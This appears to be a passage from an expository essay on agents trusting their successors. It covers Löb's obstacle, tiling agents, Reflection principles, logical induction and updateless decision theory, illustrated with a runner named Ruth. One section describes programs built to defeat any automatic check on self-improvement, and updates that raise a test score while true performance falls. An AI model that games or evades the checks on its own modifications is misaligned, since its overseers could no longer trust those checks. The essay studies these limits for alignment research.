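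Gradual change brings a further risk. Ruth in February may approve of becoming slightly more competitive by March, and Ruth in March may approve of the same change by April, until by December she is someone January's Ruth would have tried hard not to become. She may have made no mistake at any stage by the standards she held at the time. In January, Ruth could write down which changes she would regard as damage, such as running on an injured knee or dropping her friends, and reread the list every few months with someone who knew her before. She would then notice where she disagrees with her earlier self, even if she decides that her earlier self was wrong.

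## Can an agent prove that its successor deserves trust?

Ruth's list of unwelcome changes may help her notice a bad change after it has begun. A more cautious agent would rewrite itself or build a successor only after proving that the result would act well. No human lives by that standard, but a program could, and logicians have worked out in some detail the obstacles it would face.

### Approving a successor without predicting its acts

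The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, couldn't predict its moves. If they could have, they would have played as well as it did. But they had good reason to expect it to try to win, because they understood how it searched possible continuations of a game. The online reference entry *Vingean reflection* uses this example to illustrate how someone can reason about a system without knowing its exact outputs.

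The Vingean principle, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, generalises the example. An agent can't know in advance exactly what a more capable successor will do, so it has to judge the successor's design by its general properties. In the technical report *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares (2015) describe the aim as making an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even if they are far more intelligent than it is.

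In logic, the principle restricts what the agent's proof may rely on. The agent may prove that every act its successor takes will be safe, but not by working out which act the successor will take and then checking that act.

An agent whose successor is no smarter than itself is in a similar position. A forum post with the same title, *Vingean Reflection*, defines a Vingean agent as one that can choose an act without planning everything it will do later, and suggests that any agent with limited reasoning must be Vingean. The alternative is backward induction, which means making the last decision first and working back to the present. Ruth would have to decide what to do on every possible morning in March before she could decide about tomorrow. She would do better to look for a general assurance, for example that she will skip a run only when she is ill.

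### Löb's theorem

A formal system is a set of axioms with rules for deriving further statements from them. Let T be a consistent system that includes Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. A proof in T is a finite string of symbols, and we can encode each such string as a number, so T can express facts about its own proofs as facts about numbers. Let □P stand for the statement "T proves P".

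The statement □P → P then means that if T proves P, P is true. One might expect T to prove this for every P, since it seems to claim only that T's proofs are reliable. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that T can prove it only where it is no help. If T proves □P → P, then T already proves P. Demski and Garrabrant write the theorem as

□(□P → P) → □P.

The proof uses a sentence L that refers to itself: "If T proves L, then P."

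1. Suppose T proves L. T can verify its own proofs, so it also proves that it proves L. P follows from these two facts together, so T proves P. T can carry out this whole argument itself, which means that T proves □L → □P.
2. Now assume that T proves □P → P. Combining this with the first step, T proves □L → P.
3. But □L → P is just what L states, so T proves L.
4. Since T proves L, it also proves □L, and by the second step it proves P.

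If P is the false statement 0 = 1, then □P → P means that T is consistent. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this only if it can also prove 0 = 1. So a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

### Why a parent can't rely on its child's proofs

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed what this means for a parent agent that reasons in a system T and takes an action only after proving it safe. An action is safe if it will either achieve the goal or change nothing that matters. One of the parent's possible actions is to build a child that follows the same rule and also reasons in T.

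The parent can read the child's code and prove that the child will do any act b only if T proves that b is safe. To build the child, the parent must prove that the child will do any act b only if b is safe, so it has to infer "b is safe" from "T proves that b is safe". This inference has the form □P → P, so by Löb's theorem the parent can make it only for acts that it can already prove safe. It would have to examine the child's possible acts one by one, which the Vingean principle was meant to avoid. The parent therefore can't approve a child that reasons exactly as it does.

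*Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness* (Weaver, 2013) describes how odd this is in practice. A machine builds an assistant that proves theorems in the machine's own system. The assistant reports that it has proved A, and the machine has permission to act if A is true. The machine knows that A is provable but can't conclude that A is true, so it has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the proof will pass. It may have the same trouble with its own work if it has a short proof that A is provable but the proof of A itself is too long for any machine to write out.

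The parent can approve a child that reasons in a weaker system. Let T+1 be T with the added assumption that whatever T proves is true, and let T+n be the result of repeating this step n times. A parent that uses T+1 can build a child that uses T, but that child can't build another child that uses T. Starting from T+100 therefore allows a hundred generations before the system is down to T. The number of generations is still finite if the parent starts from a system that accepts the proofs of T+n for every finite n, because its first child has to use some particular T+n.

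With each step down, the family also loses some mathematical ability. In the hydra game, a player cuts heads off a branching monster, which grows new ones after each cut according to fixed rules. The player eventually wins whatever strategy she uses. Peano arithmetic can prove this for a monster of any particular height, but not for all heights at once. Peano arithmetic with the added assumption that its own proofs are true can prove the general statement, so a child that lost this assumption could no longer prove it.

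The child may still be safe. If T is reliable, so is a child that reasons in T, and a human designer who trusts T can trust the child equally. The parent is stuck because its rule requires a proof that it can't construct in its own system.

### Changing what counts as permission

An obvious remedy is to change the rule. Weaver considers a machine that treats "T proves A" as permission for anything A would permit. This machine can act on its assistant's report, and on a short proof that a long proof exists.

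The new rule still leaves gaps. Suppose the machine proves the statement "A is true, or T proves A". Proving either half would permit the act, but the machine may be unable to prove either half separately, in which case the rule doesn't permit the act. Or suppose the machine needs to know that A(n) is true for every number n. It may be able to prove that T proves A(0), A(1) and each of the others, and still be unable to prove that they are all true.

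Weaver shows that no consistent system of this kind can always close the second gap. Let A(n) be the statement that n does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in T. T can prove that it proves A(n) for every n. If n does not encode such a proof, T can confirm this with a finite check. If n does encode one, T is inconsistent and proves everything, including A(n). But if T could conclude from this that A(n) is true for every n, it would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out.

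A rule meant to allow proofs about proofs to any depth can also be too generous. Suppose an act counts as "acceptable" if it is safe or if T proves that it is acceptable. This definition guarantees that if T proves an act acceptable, the act is acceptable. By Löb's theorem, T then proves that every act is acceptable, including the dangerous ones. Ruth would be using such a rule if she let herself skip a run whenever she could show that skipping was allowed.

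### A chain that never runs out

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two ways to stop the countdown. They offered both as evidence that the obstacle isn't absolute, not as ways for a real agent to think.

The first is an endless series of systems T₀, T₁, T₂, ..., each of which includes the assumption that whatever the next one proves is true. The parent uses T₀, the child uses T₁, and no system has to include this assumption about itself. In the simplest version, however, the systems are inconsistent. If T₀ could prove 0 = 1, raising every index in the proof by one would produce a proof of 0 = 1 in T₁. T₀ can prove this implication, and it includes the assumption that T₁ proves only truths, so it can prove that it never proves 0 = 1. T₀ therefore proves its own consistency, which only an inconsistent system can do.

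To block this argument, Yudkowsky and Herreshoff attached a condition to each step. T₀ accepts the proofs of T₁ only if the number 0 does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZF, the standard set-theoretic foundation for mathematics. T₁ accepts the proofs of T₂ only if the number 1 does not encode one, and so on. Any particular number is easy to check, so each parent can approve its child. But to raise all the indices at once, T₀ would need to prove that no number encodes such a proof. This would mean proving ZF consistent, which T₀ is too weak to do.

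The repaired chain is consistent, and trust within it never runs out, but its agents must hold a strange belief. If T₀ is extended with the assumption that ZF is consistent, the old argument produces a contradiction. T₀ can prove this, so it also proves that ZF is inconsistent. A parent doesn't rely on this belief when it approves its child, since that takes only a true and easily checked fact about one number. Still, every agent in the chain is committed to a claim about set theory that is almost certainly false. Such a false belief may do no harm in a machine that moves boxes, but it is harder to accept in one that is supposed to be reliable because it acts on proof.

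Parametric polymorphism, the other method, lets parent and child share a single system. The system includes a symbol k for a whole number whose value it can't determine. Under a new axiom, if k is greater than 0, anything the system proves is true when k is replaced by k − 1. So if the child proves that an act will keep the goal safe for k steps, the parent can infer that the act will keep it safe for k − 1 steps, provided that k is greater than 0.

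The axiom is consistent whatever number k stands for. If k is 0, the axiom makes no claim, so it can't be false. If all the system's theorems are true when k is some number n, then the axiom and the theorems that depend on it are true when k is n + 1. By induction, the theorems are true for every k.

The designers can see from outside that k may be as large as they like, so the guarantee can cover as many steps as they care about. But the agent itself can show only that its successor will be safe for an unknown number of steps, and that number falls by one each time it delegates. It also isn't clear what an agent would mean by k or why it would believe the axiom.

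### Assertible instead of true

Weaver keeps the single system but changes the concept the agent applies to its proofs. A statement is "assertible" if it has a perfect rational justification. His system has an axiom that if P is true, then P is assertible, but no axiom for the converse. Other axioms carry assertibility through "and", "or", "every" and ordinary inference, and a final one makes the system's other axioms assertible.

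The system can then prove that every one of its theorems is assertible by going through a proof line by line. It can also prove that its own consistency is assertible. This doesn't conflict with Gödel's theorem, because the system still can't prove that it is consistent.

Assertibility closes both gaps in the earlier rule. For the first, suppose the machine has proved "A is true, or the system proves A". If A is true, the first axiom makes it assertible. If the system proves A, it is assertible because all the system's theorems are. Either way A is assertible, and a designer can let the machine act on that. For the second, if the system proves each A(n), then each A(n) is assertible, and so is the statement that they are all true. Weaver proves that if the arithmetical axioms he starts from are true, the system will never prove that a false statement of arithmetic is assertible.

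The drawback is a weaker logic. Weaver's machine can't assume that every statement either is or isn't assertible, although ordinary logic allows this for any property. It also can't move from "assertible" to "true", because that would lead to a contradiction with the sentence L, "L is not assertible". If L were true, it would be assertible by the first axiom, which contradicts L. So L is false. If the machine could also infer L from "L is assertible", it would conclude that L isn't assertible, because L is false. That conclusion is L itself, so the machine would have proved L both true and false.

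Weaver's approach seems to cost less than the other two, since the machine ends up with neither a false belief about set theory nor a mysterious number. But part of the trust now comes from the designer, who decided that assertible statements are good enough to act on. The machine follows that decision without being able to prove in general that what is assertible is true. (Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013, as Demski and colleagues note, that Löb's obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities.)

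### The five-and-ten problem

Löb's theorem can also mislead an agent about its own choice. Demski and Garrabrant's five-and-ten problem, in which a program takes five dollars when it could have had ten, shows how. The program has its own code and the code of its world, and the world simply pays out whatever amount the program takes. The program spends a long time looking for proofs of statements of the form

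"If I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y."

The agent takes 5 if it finds a proof in which x is greater than y, and otherwise takes 10. This rule looks harmless, since taking 5 is no better than taking 10.

Let P be the statement "If I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0." Suppose P is provable. Given enough time, the program will find the proof and take 5. The first half of P is then true because the program took 5 and got 5. The second half is also true because, in standard logic, an if-statement is true whenever its first part is false, and "I take 10" is false. So if P is provable, P is true. The program can prove this implication, written □P → P, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P. It finds this proof, which Demski and Garrabrant call a "spurious proof", and takes the five dollars.

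Searching for longer doesn't help, since the program goes wrong only if it searches for long enough. A program that checks short proofs first and acts on the first one it finds will take the ten dollars here, because the genuine proof is very short in such a simple world. But spurious proofs can be short too, and genuine proofs get much longer as the world becomes harder to predict, while spurious ones don't.

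Giving an agent some uncertainty about itself doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that is confident it will take the left-hand path, because it believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It then expects going right to be a disaster, since a damaged agent would do other harmful things. If it always goes left for this reason, it has learned nothing about the right-hand path.

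A better method is to make the agent try each option occasionally, at moments it can't predict. Over many similar choices, it will learn what each option leads to. But an act can have different results as a regular practice than as a rare accident. Suppose such an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its code. An occasional unpredictable theft might go unpunished and look profitable. But if the agent concluded that stealing was a good policy, the interviewer would see that in its code and wouldn't hire it.

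Building a successor is also a choice, so an agent that compares designs by proof could make the same mistake. It might prove that the better design would be worthless, and the proof would rest only on the fact that it won't build that design. People don't seem to reason this way about banknotes, but Ruth could hold a belief with a similar effect. She might believe that she would run in the rain only if she were desperate, and that such a run would be miserable. While she believes this, she stays in bed when it rains, so she never finds out what an ordinary wet run is like.

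### No check accepts exactly the improvements

A proof may be too much to demand. The agent could instead run an automatic check on each proposed change and adopt the ones that pass. In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) asked whether any such check could accept all the real improvements and nothing else. Their model covers any computable procedure that always finishes with a yes or a no, such as a set of software tests or a second program that reviews the change.

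Their answer is no, even for a very simple measure of quality. Give a program a score of 1 if it eventually outputs 1 when it receives the input 0, and otherwise a score of 0. The present program, p, outputs 0 and so scores 0. A proposed replacement, q, is therefore an improvement exactly if it outputs 1. Now let q be a program that runs the check on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for. (Kleene's theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own text in this way.)

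| Verdict on q | What q outputs | Why the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 0 | q is no better than p |
| Reject | 1 | q is an improvement |

So q is good if rejected and bad if accepted, like the box that flashes whichever light nobody predicted. Rice's theorem already implied that no perfect check exists. The new proof shows how to construct, for any given check, a program that it misjudges, and Moser and colleagues extend the construction to an easier task.

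In that task, a search procedure receives a source of proposals and only has to return one improvement if any exists. It may even read the code of the source. Suppose the first proposal is a program that outputs 0 if the search returns it and 1 if the search returns anything else, and every other proposal is a copy of p. If the search returns the first proposal, that program is no better than p. If it doesn't, the first proposal is an improvement, and the search has either returned a copy of p or wrongly reported that no improvement exists.

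The same limit applies to a check that uses randomness. Suppose a check tosses coins and gives the wrong answer at most one time in three. Another program could run the check on every possible sequence of tosses and take the majority answer. That program would always be right, which the first result shows is impossible. Keeping the check's code secret makes it harder for someone to write the program that defeats it, but such a program still exists.

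A check can block every bad change by rejecting all changes, or catch every good one by accepting them all. A more useful compromise is to accept a change only if it comes with a proof that it is an improvement. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed such a design, the Gödel machine, which rewrites its code only after finding a proof that the rewrite will raise its expected utility. If its proof system is reliable, the machine never accepts a change for the worse, but Moser and colleagues show that this kind of check must miss infinitely many real improvements. This is because showing that one program is better than another can require showing that the other will run forever without producing the right answer, and no proof system can prove every truth of that sort.

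These results cover the worst case. Programs may still be able to improve themselves, and a good check for a limited kind of change may still be possible. The results also don't apply to a check that consults a human, because a human is not a computable procedure that always finishes, though people might not do any better.

### What limited testing recovers

In practice, testers set a time limit and look at a limited number of proposals. Moser and colleagues show that a perfect search is then possible if the standard has the same time limit. For example, the standard can give a program a score of 1 only if it outputs 1 within a fixed number of steps. The search runs each proposal in turn, stops it at the limit, and returns the first that scores higher than the present program.

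The program that defeated the unlimited search fails here because it would have to run the whole search inside itself. The search may run every proposal up to the time limit, so the whole search takes longer than that limit. The program therefore can't finish in time and scores 0, so passing it over is the correct result.

But a guarantee about the limited score doesn't extend to the true score. Moser and colleagues construct a series of updates in which the limited score rises at every step while the true score falls. Suppose there are ten tasks, and the original program completes all of them correctly but too slowly for the test. Each update makes the program fast enough at one more task but makes it fail at another.

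| Version | Fast and correct | Slow and correct | Wrong | Test score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| First update | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Second update | 2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Third update | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| Fourth update | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Fifth update | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The test gives the same result for a slow correct answer as for a wrong one, so it detects the gains but not the losses. Nobody designed these programs to exploit the test, and none of them refers to itself. The example is contrived, though, and doesn't show how often real updates would follow such a path.

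Ruth would risk the same thing if she judged each new training routine by a two-week trial. One routine might give her an extra run a week but wear down her knee over six months. She could adopt several changes like this that each passed the trial, and end the year less fit than she began. This differs from drift in her values, because she wants the same thing throughout but measures it badly.

Moser and colleagues suggest using a short test for each update and an occasional longer one. In the example above, a longer time limit would have exposed the loss after the first update. It is still an open question how fast the true score can fall when the source of the updates adapts to the timing of the longer tests.

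## Can an agent trust its successor without proof?

Ruth relies on the person she will be in March to pay the rent and to notice if her knee swells, though she has never proved anything about that person. Philosophers have asked when someone should rely on what she will later believe, and decision theorists have asked when she should leave her later self free to act.

### Deferring to one's later opinion

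In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule called Reflection. Let Cr₀(A) be the probability Ruth gives to a statement A now, and Cr₁(A) the probability she will give it later. The rule is

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

Ruth's current probability for A, given that she will later assign it probability r, should be r. Her current probability for A should therefore be the average of the probabilities she might later assign, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks she is equally likely to be 80 or 40 per cent sure in March that she can finish a marathon this year, she should be 60 per cent sure today.

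Van Fraassen defended the rule by showing that anyone who breaks it will accept bets that together guarantee a loss, which philosophers call a Dutch book. Suppose Ruth thinks there is an even chance that in March she will be 80 per cent sure of finishing the marathon. Today, she thinks that even if she does become that sure, her chance of finishing is only 50 per cent. A bookmaker pays her 50 euros for a promise of 100 if she finishes, and they agree to cancel the deal if she is not 80 per cent sure in March. If she is, she will think 80 euros a fair price to be released from the promise, and he makes 30. He also bets her 15 euros, at even odds, that she won't become 80 per cent sure. He ends up 15 euros ahead either way, although Ruth thought each bet fair when she made it.

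The rule has absurd consequences for someone who expects her judgement to fail. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) collects several examples. In one by David Christensen, a drug called LSQ makes people 99 per cent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. If Ruth knows she is about to take it, Reflection requires her to be 99 per cent sure already. In another, by William Talbott, she is eating spaghetti and knows that she will later forget what she ate, remembering only that she has spaghetti at one dinner in ten. Reflection requires her to be only 10 per cent confident, while she is eating it, that her dinner is spaghetti.

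The rule that an agent should adopt the probabilities she expects to have later can fail even if her memory is perfect. Frank Arntzenius imagines monks who toss a coin to decide whether to take a traveller to Shangri-la by the mountains or by the sea. If she goes by sea, they will replace her memories of the journey with memories of the mountains. If she goes by the mountains, her memories will be accurate, but once she arrives she won't be able to tell them from false ones, so she will give the mountain route a probability of one half. She obviously shouldn't give it that probability while she is on the path and can see the mountains.

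Van Fraassen (1995) observed that most of his critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that he would not be himself when he heard the sirens. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast instead of deferring to the opinions he was about to have.

### Correcting for expected mistakes

Briggs keeps the rule but limits it to agents who are certain of two things. They must be certain that they will respond to new evidence by conditionalization, the standard method, which means adopting the probability they already gave A on the supposition of that evidence. They must also be certain that the evidence will be true. LSQ violates one condition or the other, depending on whether it distorts a person's reasoning or gives her false evidence. Briggs also assumes that the agent knows her own present probabilities exactly, which is a lot to ask of Ruth. (Van Fraassen (2023), in *Reflection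 and conditionalization*, discusses work by Michael Rescorla that relaxes this kind of assumption.)

Hardly anyone can be certain of never making a mistake, so Briggs adds a version for everybody else:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D.

D is the amount by which the agent expects r to exceed what her evidence will support. In an example adapted from Patrick Maher, a magician called Persi tells people how a fair coin has landed and always convinces them completely. If he reports heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows the result. Otherwise he is guessing, with an even chance of being right. His report therefore supports heads to a degree of 0.9 + 0.05 = 0.95. On the supposition that she will become certain of heads, an agent should set D at 0.05 and be 95 per cent sure of heads.

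Ruth can use the same correction when considering whether to join the running club whose members train through injuries. She expects that after a year there she will be 90 per cent sure that running on a sore knee is harmless. If the members have good evidence, 90 per cent will be the right figure. If they only wear down her caution, the evidence will support no more than 20 per cent. If she thinks these are equally likely, D is ½ × 0 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.35, and she should be 55 per cent sure now, given that she expects to be persuaded.

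The correction can also be zero for an agent with poor judgement. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock describe "Rational Joe", who expects to overrate his evidence about as often as he underrates it. The errors cancel, so Joe obeys Reflection, but Briggs regards this as a lucky coincidence. Joe obeys it because he can't predict in which direction his later judgement will err, not because he trusts that judgement.

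Briggs accepts that Reflection can require someone to lower her confidence before contrary evidence arrives, which some readers will dislike. In one example, a scientist at a small university thinks she has made an important discovery, but she knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt their discoveries within three months, and with good reason. Luc Bovens, who devised a version of the case, uses it against Reflection, because expecting contrary evidence seems different from having it. Briggs replies that if the scientist really expects true evidence that won't mislead her, and expects to respond to it properly, she should lower her confidence now. Briggs seems to be right, because the scientist already knows her colleagues' record, and that record is evidence about her discovery.

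The bookmaker can still make money from Ruth if she is about to take LSQ, but Briggs argues that this exposes "self-doubt" rather than incoherence. Someone who believes both A and not-A is incoherent, but someone who believes that she holds two such beliefs may be coherent and well informed about her own confusion. Ruth breaks Reflection because she suspects that her later opinions will be bad, and if she is right, the fault lies in them.

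The corrected rule follows from the laws of probability, so it is always true, but its usefulness depends on how accurately the agent estimates D. Heidhues and colleagues' agent, who was sure her motives were better than they really were, would have set D at zero and trusted herself completely.

### Beliefs as prices in a market

Ruth's opinions also change when she simply thinks for longer. Standard probability theory doesn't allow for this, because it requires an agent to be certain of everything that follows from what she is certain of. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows from ordinary arithmetic, so she must be as sure of it as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) designed an agent that can be unsure of such facts and improve its estimates by working on them.

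"Logical Induction" treats the agent's probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 10 cents means a probability of 10 per cent. Imaginary traders look for mistakes in the prices. The agent is a "logical inductor" if no trader that can work out its trades fairly quickly can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. If the price of a statement kept swinging up and down forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high, so a logical inductor's prices must settle. If no quick calculation can predict the distant digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" must approach 10 cents.

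Such an agent can learn to believe a reliable source before it can check the source's claims. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, compares the agent to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who verifies enough of the theorems Srinivasa Ramanujan produced without proofs to start believing new ones, even when a proof would be far too long for him. Unlike Weaver's machine, a logical inductor could rely on its assistant's record without checking each proof.

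A logical inductor can also learn about its own probabilities. Suppose a friend with a very precise brain scanner asks Ruth how likely she finds this claim: "At ten tomorrow you will give this claim a probability below 80 per cent." If she becomes sure that the claim is true or sure that it is false, she will be wrong. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor's probabilities for a series of such claims approach 80 per cent, coming so close that no quick calculation can determine which side of 80 per cent they will fall on. The contrary machine that consulted a reflective oracle similarly ended up at one half.

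The theory includes two results about the inductor's later beliefs. The first is that its present probability for a statement comes to match the average of the probabilities it expects to have later. This is the weaker consequence of Reflection that Ruth used for her marathon, and it isn't enough for trust. Suppose an agent gives a statement a probability of 50 per cent today and expects to find out whether it is true, but also expects to become certain that it is true if it is false, and certain that it is false if it is true. The average of its later probabilities is 50 per cent, as the result requires, but the agent would be irrational to trust its later self.

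The second result rules this out. Roughly, for any statement φ and any probability p,

P_now(φ | P_later(φ) > p) ≳ p,

where ≳ means "is at least about". If someone asks a logical inductor how likely φ is, supposing that it will later be more than 95 per cent sure of φ, it answers with at least about 95 per cent, even if it finds φ unlikely today. This resembles the statement □φ → φ that caused the trouble with Löb's theorem, but here high confidence takes the place of proof, and the obstacle disappears.

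As written, the formula is slightly too strong. Let φ be "I will later give φ a probability below one half." If a sensible agent supposes that the later probability will be one half or more, φ is false under that supposition, so the agent gives it a probability near zero now. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore give the present agent only slightly imprecise information about its later probabilities. The agent finds φ very unlikely if it supposes that its later probability for φ is exactly one half, but gives φ a probability of about one half if it supposes only that the later probability is extremely close to one half. So the agent trusts its later self in general but can still judge paradoxical sentences better than its later self does.

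Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". It wastes resources, and its good properties appear only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that takes. Its trust in its future self is also easier to achieve than Ruth's, because the theorem concerns what the same algorithm will compute if nothing like LSQ disturbs it. For an agent that may change how it thinks between January and March, the question is closer to when one inductor should trust a different one. According to MATS's mentor profile *Abram Demski*, Demski is now working on this question, with one inductor representing human intellectual progress and the other the progress of AI.

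### Paying up after losing the toss

A person can trust her later self's opinions without trusting what she will do. For example, Ruth knows on Sunday night that running is good for her, and she will still know it at six on Monday, but she will stay in bed. Demski, who has worked on trust between agents that choose actions by expected utility, writes in a comment on *seeking collaborators* that he has lost interest in the approach based on Löb's theorem. He thinks it is a mistake to look for a logical proof that every action will be safe, and would rather show that the system as a whole has certain properties and will keep them.

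His results use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. An agent that follows UDT does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning its situation. Vladimir Nesov's "counterfactual mugging", also from 2009, shows how this differs from the usual theories. Omega, the predictor from Newcomb's problem, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $100 if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. The agent knows all this, and the coin has landed heads.

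Causal and evidential decision theorists both keep the $10, since paying now gains them nothing. But before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth

½ × (−$10) + ½ × $100 = $45,

and being one that refuses is worth nothing. The UDT agent pays. Its calculation uses its prior, the probabilities it had before the toss, and so the news that the coin landed heads doesn't change its mind.

Demski and colleagues suggest thinking of UDT as a concern for the total welfare of one's possible selves. The self who sees heads gives up $10 so that the self who would have seen tails can have $100. Pettigrew's method for Aneri balanced past, present and future selves in a similar way. But unlike Aneri's future self, the self with the $100 will never exist, and a critic can fairly ask why anyone should pay for its sake. Parfit's answer to Gauthier would apply here too: it may be rational to become someone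 who pays even if the payment itself is not rational. In return, UDT's followers are consistent over time. They seem to have no need to bind themselves in advance, because they already do what they would have bound themselves to do.

The theory depends heavily on the prior. Suppose Omega's coin has an unknown bias, with every bias equally likely, and Omega first tosses it a few times so that the agent can estimate the bias. If Omega rewards the agent for what it would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them and pay only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. Above that, the expected loss from paying $10 is greater than the expected gain from the $100 reward. If Omega instead averages over everything the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore the tosses and pay, even after a long run of heads. A prior that was badly wrong about the coin would be harder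 to correct for in the second case.

Dai also found a flaw in his first version, UDT 1.0, which chooses one response at a time. Suppose someone offers the agent a red and a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second round, and offers the buttons again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times and nothing otherwise. Let q be the probability it gives to pressing green in the other round. Green is worth 10q and red 5(1 − q), so if q is below one third, it presses red. If it reasons this way in both rounds, it gets $5 instead of $10. Dai's second version, UDT 1.1, avoids this problem by choosing its whole policy at once.

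### When one moment trusts another

Demski and colleagues say that one agent-moment trusts another if the first would not prefer to modify the second, given the opportunity. This definition is relative to a list of possible modifications, so Ruth may be content to leave her March self's taste in music alone and still want to change what it does at six in the morning. A set of properties "tiles" if earlier moments trust later ones in this sense, so the agent has no motive to change those properties. Every property that the argument for trust relies on must also tile. If Ruth trusts her later self only because it will reread her list of unwelcome changes, she also needs it to keep rereading the list.

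Trust in this sense doesn't have to be deserved. The naive Ruth trusted her Monday self, and her Monday self stayed in bed.

For UDT 1.1, trust is easy to prove. Demski and colleagues assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's outcome depends only on how it behaves. An agent may do worse for walking east, since it could walk another way, but not for being written in C++ rather than Python. Some such assumption seems unavoidable, because otherwise agents could do worse just for staying as they are. For any policy that includes a self-modification, such as "on Sunday, rewire myself to run on Monday", another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, such as "on Sunday, go through the motions of rewiring, and on Monday, run". In a fair world the two policies are worth the same, so the agent never strictly prefers the one with the modification.

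The proof is short because the agent chooses its whole policy in one calculation, so it never has to rely on a later decision. To do this, it would need to foresee every one of Ruth's mornings. That conflicts with the Vingean principle that an agent should be able to trust a successor whose acts it can't predict.

UDT 1.0 is more promising because it makes each choice while still unsure about the others. Demski and colleagues first prove that it trusts itself if it never faces a trap like the one with the buttons. They find this unsatisfying too, because that condition amounts to assuming that the agent's decisions are good by its own standards. Their main theorem derives trust from what the agent knows about how it decides.

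### Trusting a rule without knowing its results

An example helps explain the theorem. A version of Ruth follows UDT 1.0 and owns a pill that will make her run on Monday. A dummy pill looks the same but does nothing. The table gives an invented value for each pair of acts.

| Sunday night | Runs on Monday | Stays in bed on Monday |
|---|---|---|
| Puts her shoes by the door | 10 | 4 |
| Goes straight to bed | 7 | 5 |
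| Takes the dummy pill | 8 | 3 |

Will she want the real pill? The theorem has five assumptions:

- **Limited Self-Modification.** Each modification fixes exactly one response, and it can't be the response of making that same modification. It also can't force a further self-modification. The pill fixes what Ruth does on Monday at six and nothing else.
- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A modification is worth as much as going through the motions would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway. The pill is worth the same as the dummy followed by a run, which is 8.
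- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** The best pair in the table is shoes and a run, worth 10. Suppose Ruth learns only that on Monday she will do whatever belongs to the best pair, and not that this means running. Her best act for Sunday must then look worth at least 10 to her. ("Argmax" is the mathematical term for the option that scores highest.)
- **Action Coordination.** Ruth is certain that Monday's act in the best pair is also the one that looks best when she considers Monday by itself. This rules out traps like the one with the buttons.
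- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** Ruth is certain that on Monday she will do whatever UDT 1.0 recommends.

Fine-Grained Fairness implies that the pill is worth 8, which can't exceed the value of the best pair, 10. Faith in Joint Argmax implies that Ruth expects at least 10 from her best act on Sunday if she supposes that she will do her part of the best pair on Monday. Action Coordination implies that this is the same as supposing that she will do whatever looks best to her on Monday. Knowledge of Decision Procedure implies that she is already certain she will do that, so she expects at least 10 from her best ordinary act on Sunday even without the supposition. She therefore has no reason to want the pill.

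Ruth didn't have to work out that she will run. She knows the rule she will use to decide on Monday but not what it will recommend, which is why the theorem improves on the one for UDT 1.1. However, the theorem shows only that she won't strictly prefer the real pill. If taking the dummy pill and then running had been the best combination, the real pill would have been equally good, and she might have taken it.

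The theorem requires every decision to use the same prior and utility function. The real Ruth doesn't meet this requirement, because at six she counts only half of any later benefit. She can't be certain that she will follow Sunday's rule on Monday, and if she is sophisticated, she is certain she will break it.

### Knowing how good the next move will be

Demski and colleagues criticize their own assumption about the best pair. It requires Ruth to know how good her act on Monday will be, even if she doesn't know which act she will choose. They compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is, and call it "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

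The assumption matters because an agent that doubts its later choices has a reason to restrict them. Suppose Ruth knows that she will try to choose well on Monday, but she hasn't worked out what that involves and expects only 7 from putting out her shoes. The pill is worth 8, so she takes it. This leaves her 2 worse off, since she would have run anyway. If she had instead overestimated and expected 12, she would satisfy the assumption and not take the pill. Demski and colleagues mention in passing that an overestimate would also suffice, so an agent can meet the conditions of the theorem by being overconfident.

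They also note that the proof needs an agent that can assign probabilities to its own probabilities. A known framework allows this without contradiction, but no real computer could run it. Reflective oracles have a related drawback. Demski argues in *seeking collaborators* that an agent with such an oracle can foresee the result of any computation, including its own, and can trust its successor only in the easy way, by predicting what the successor will do.

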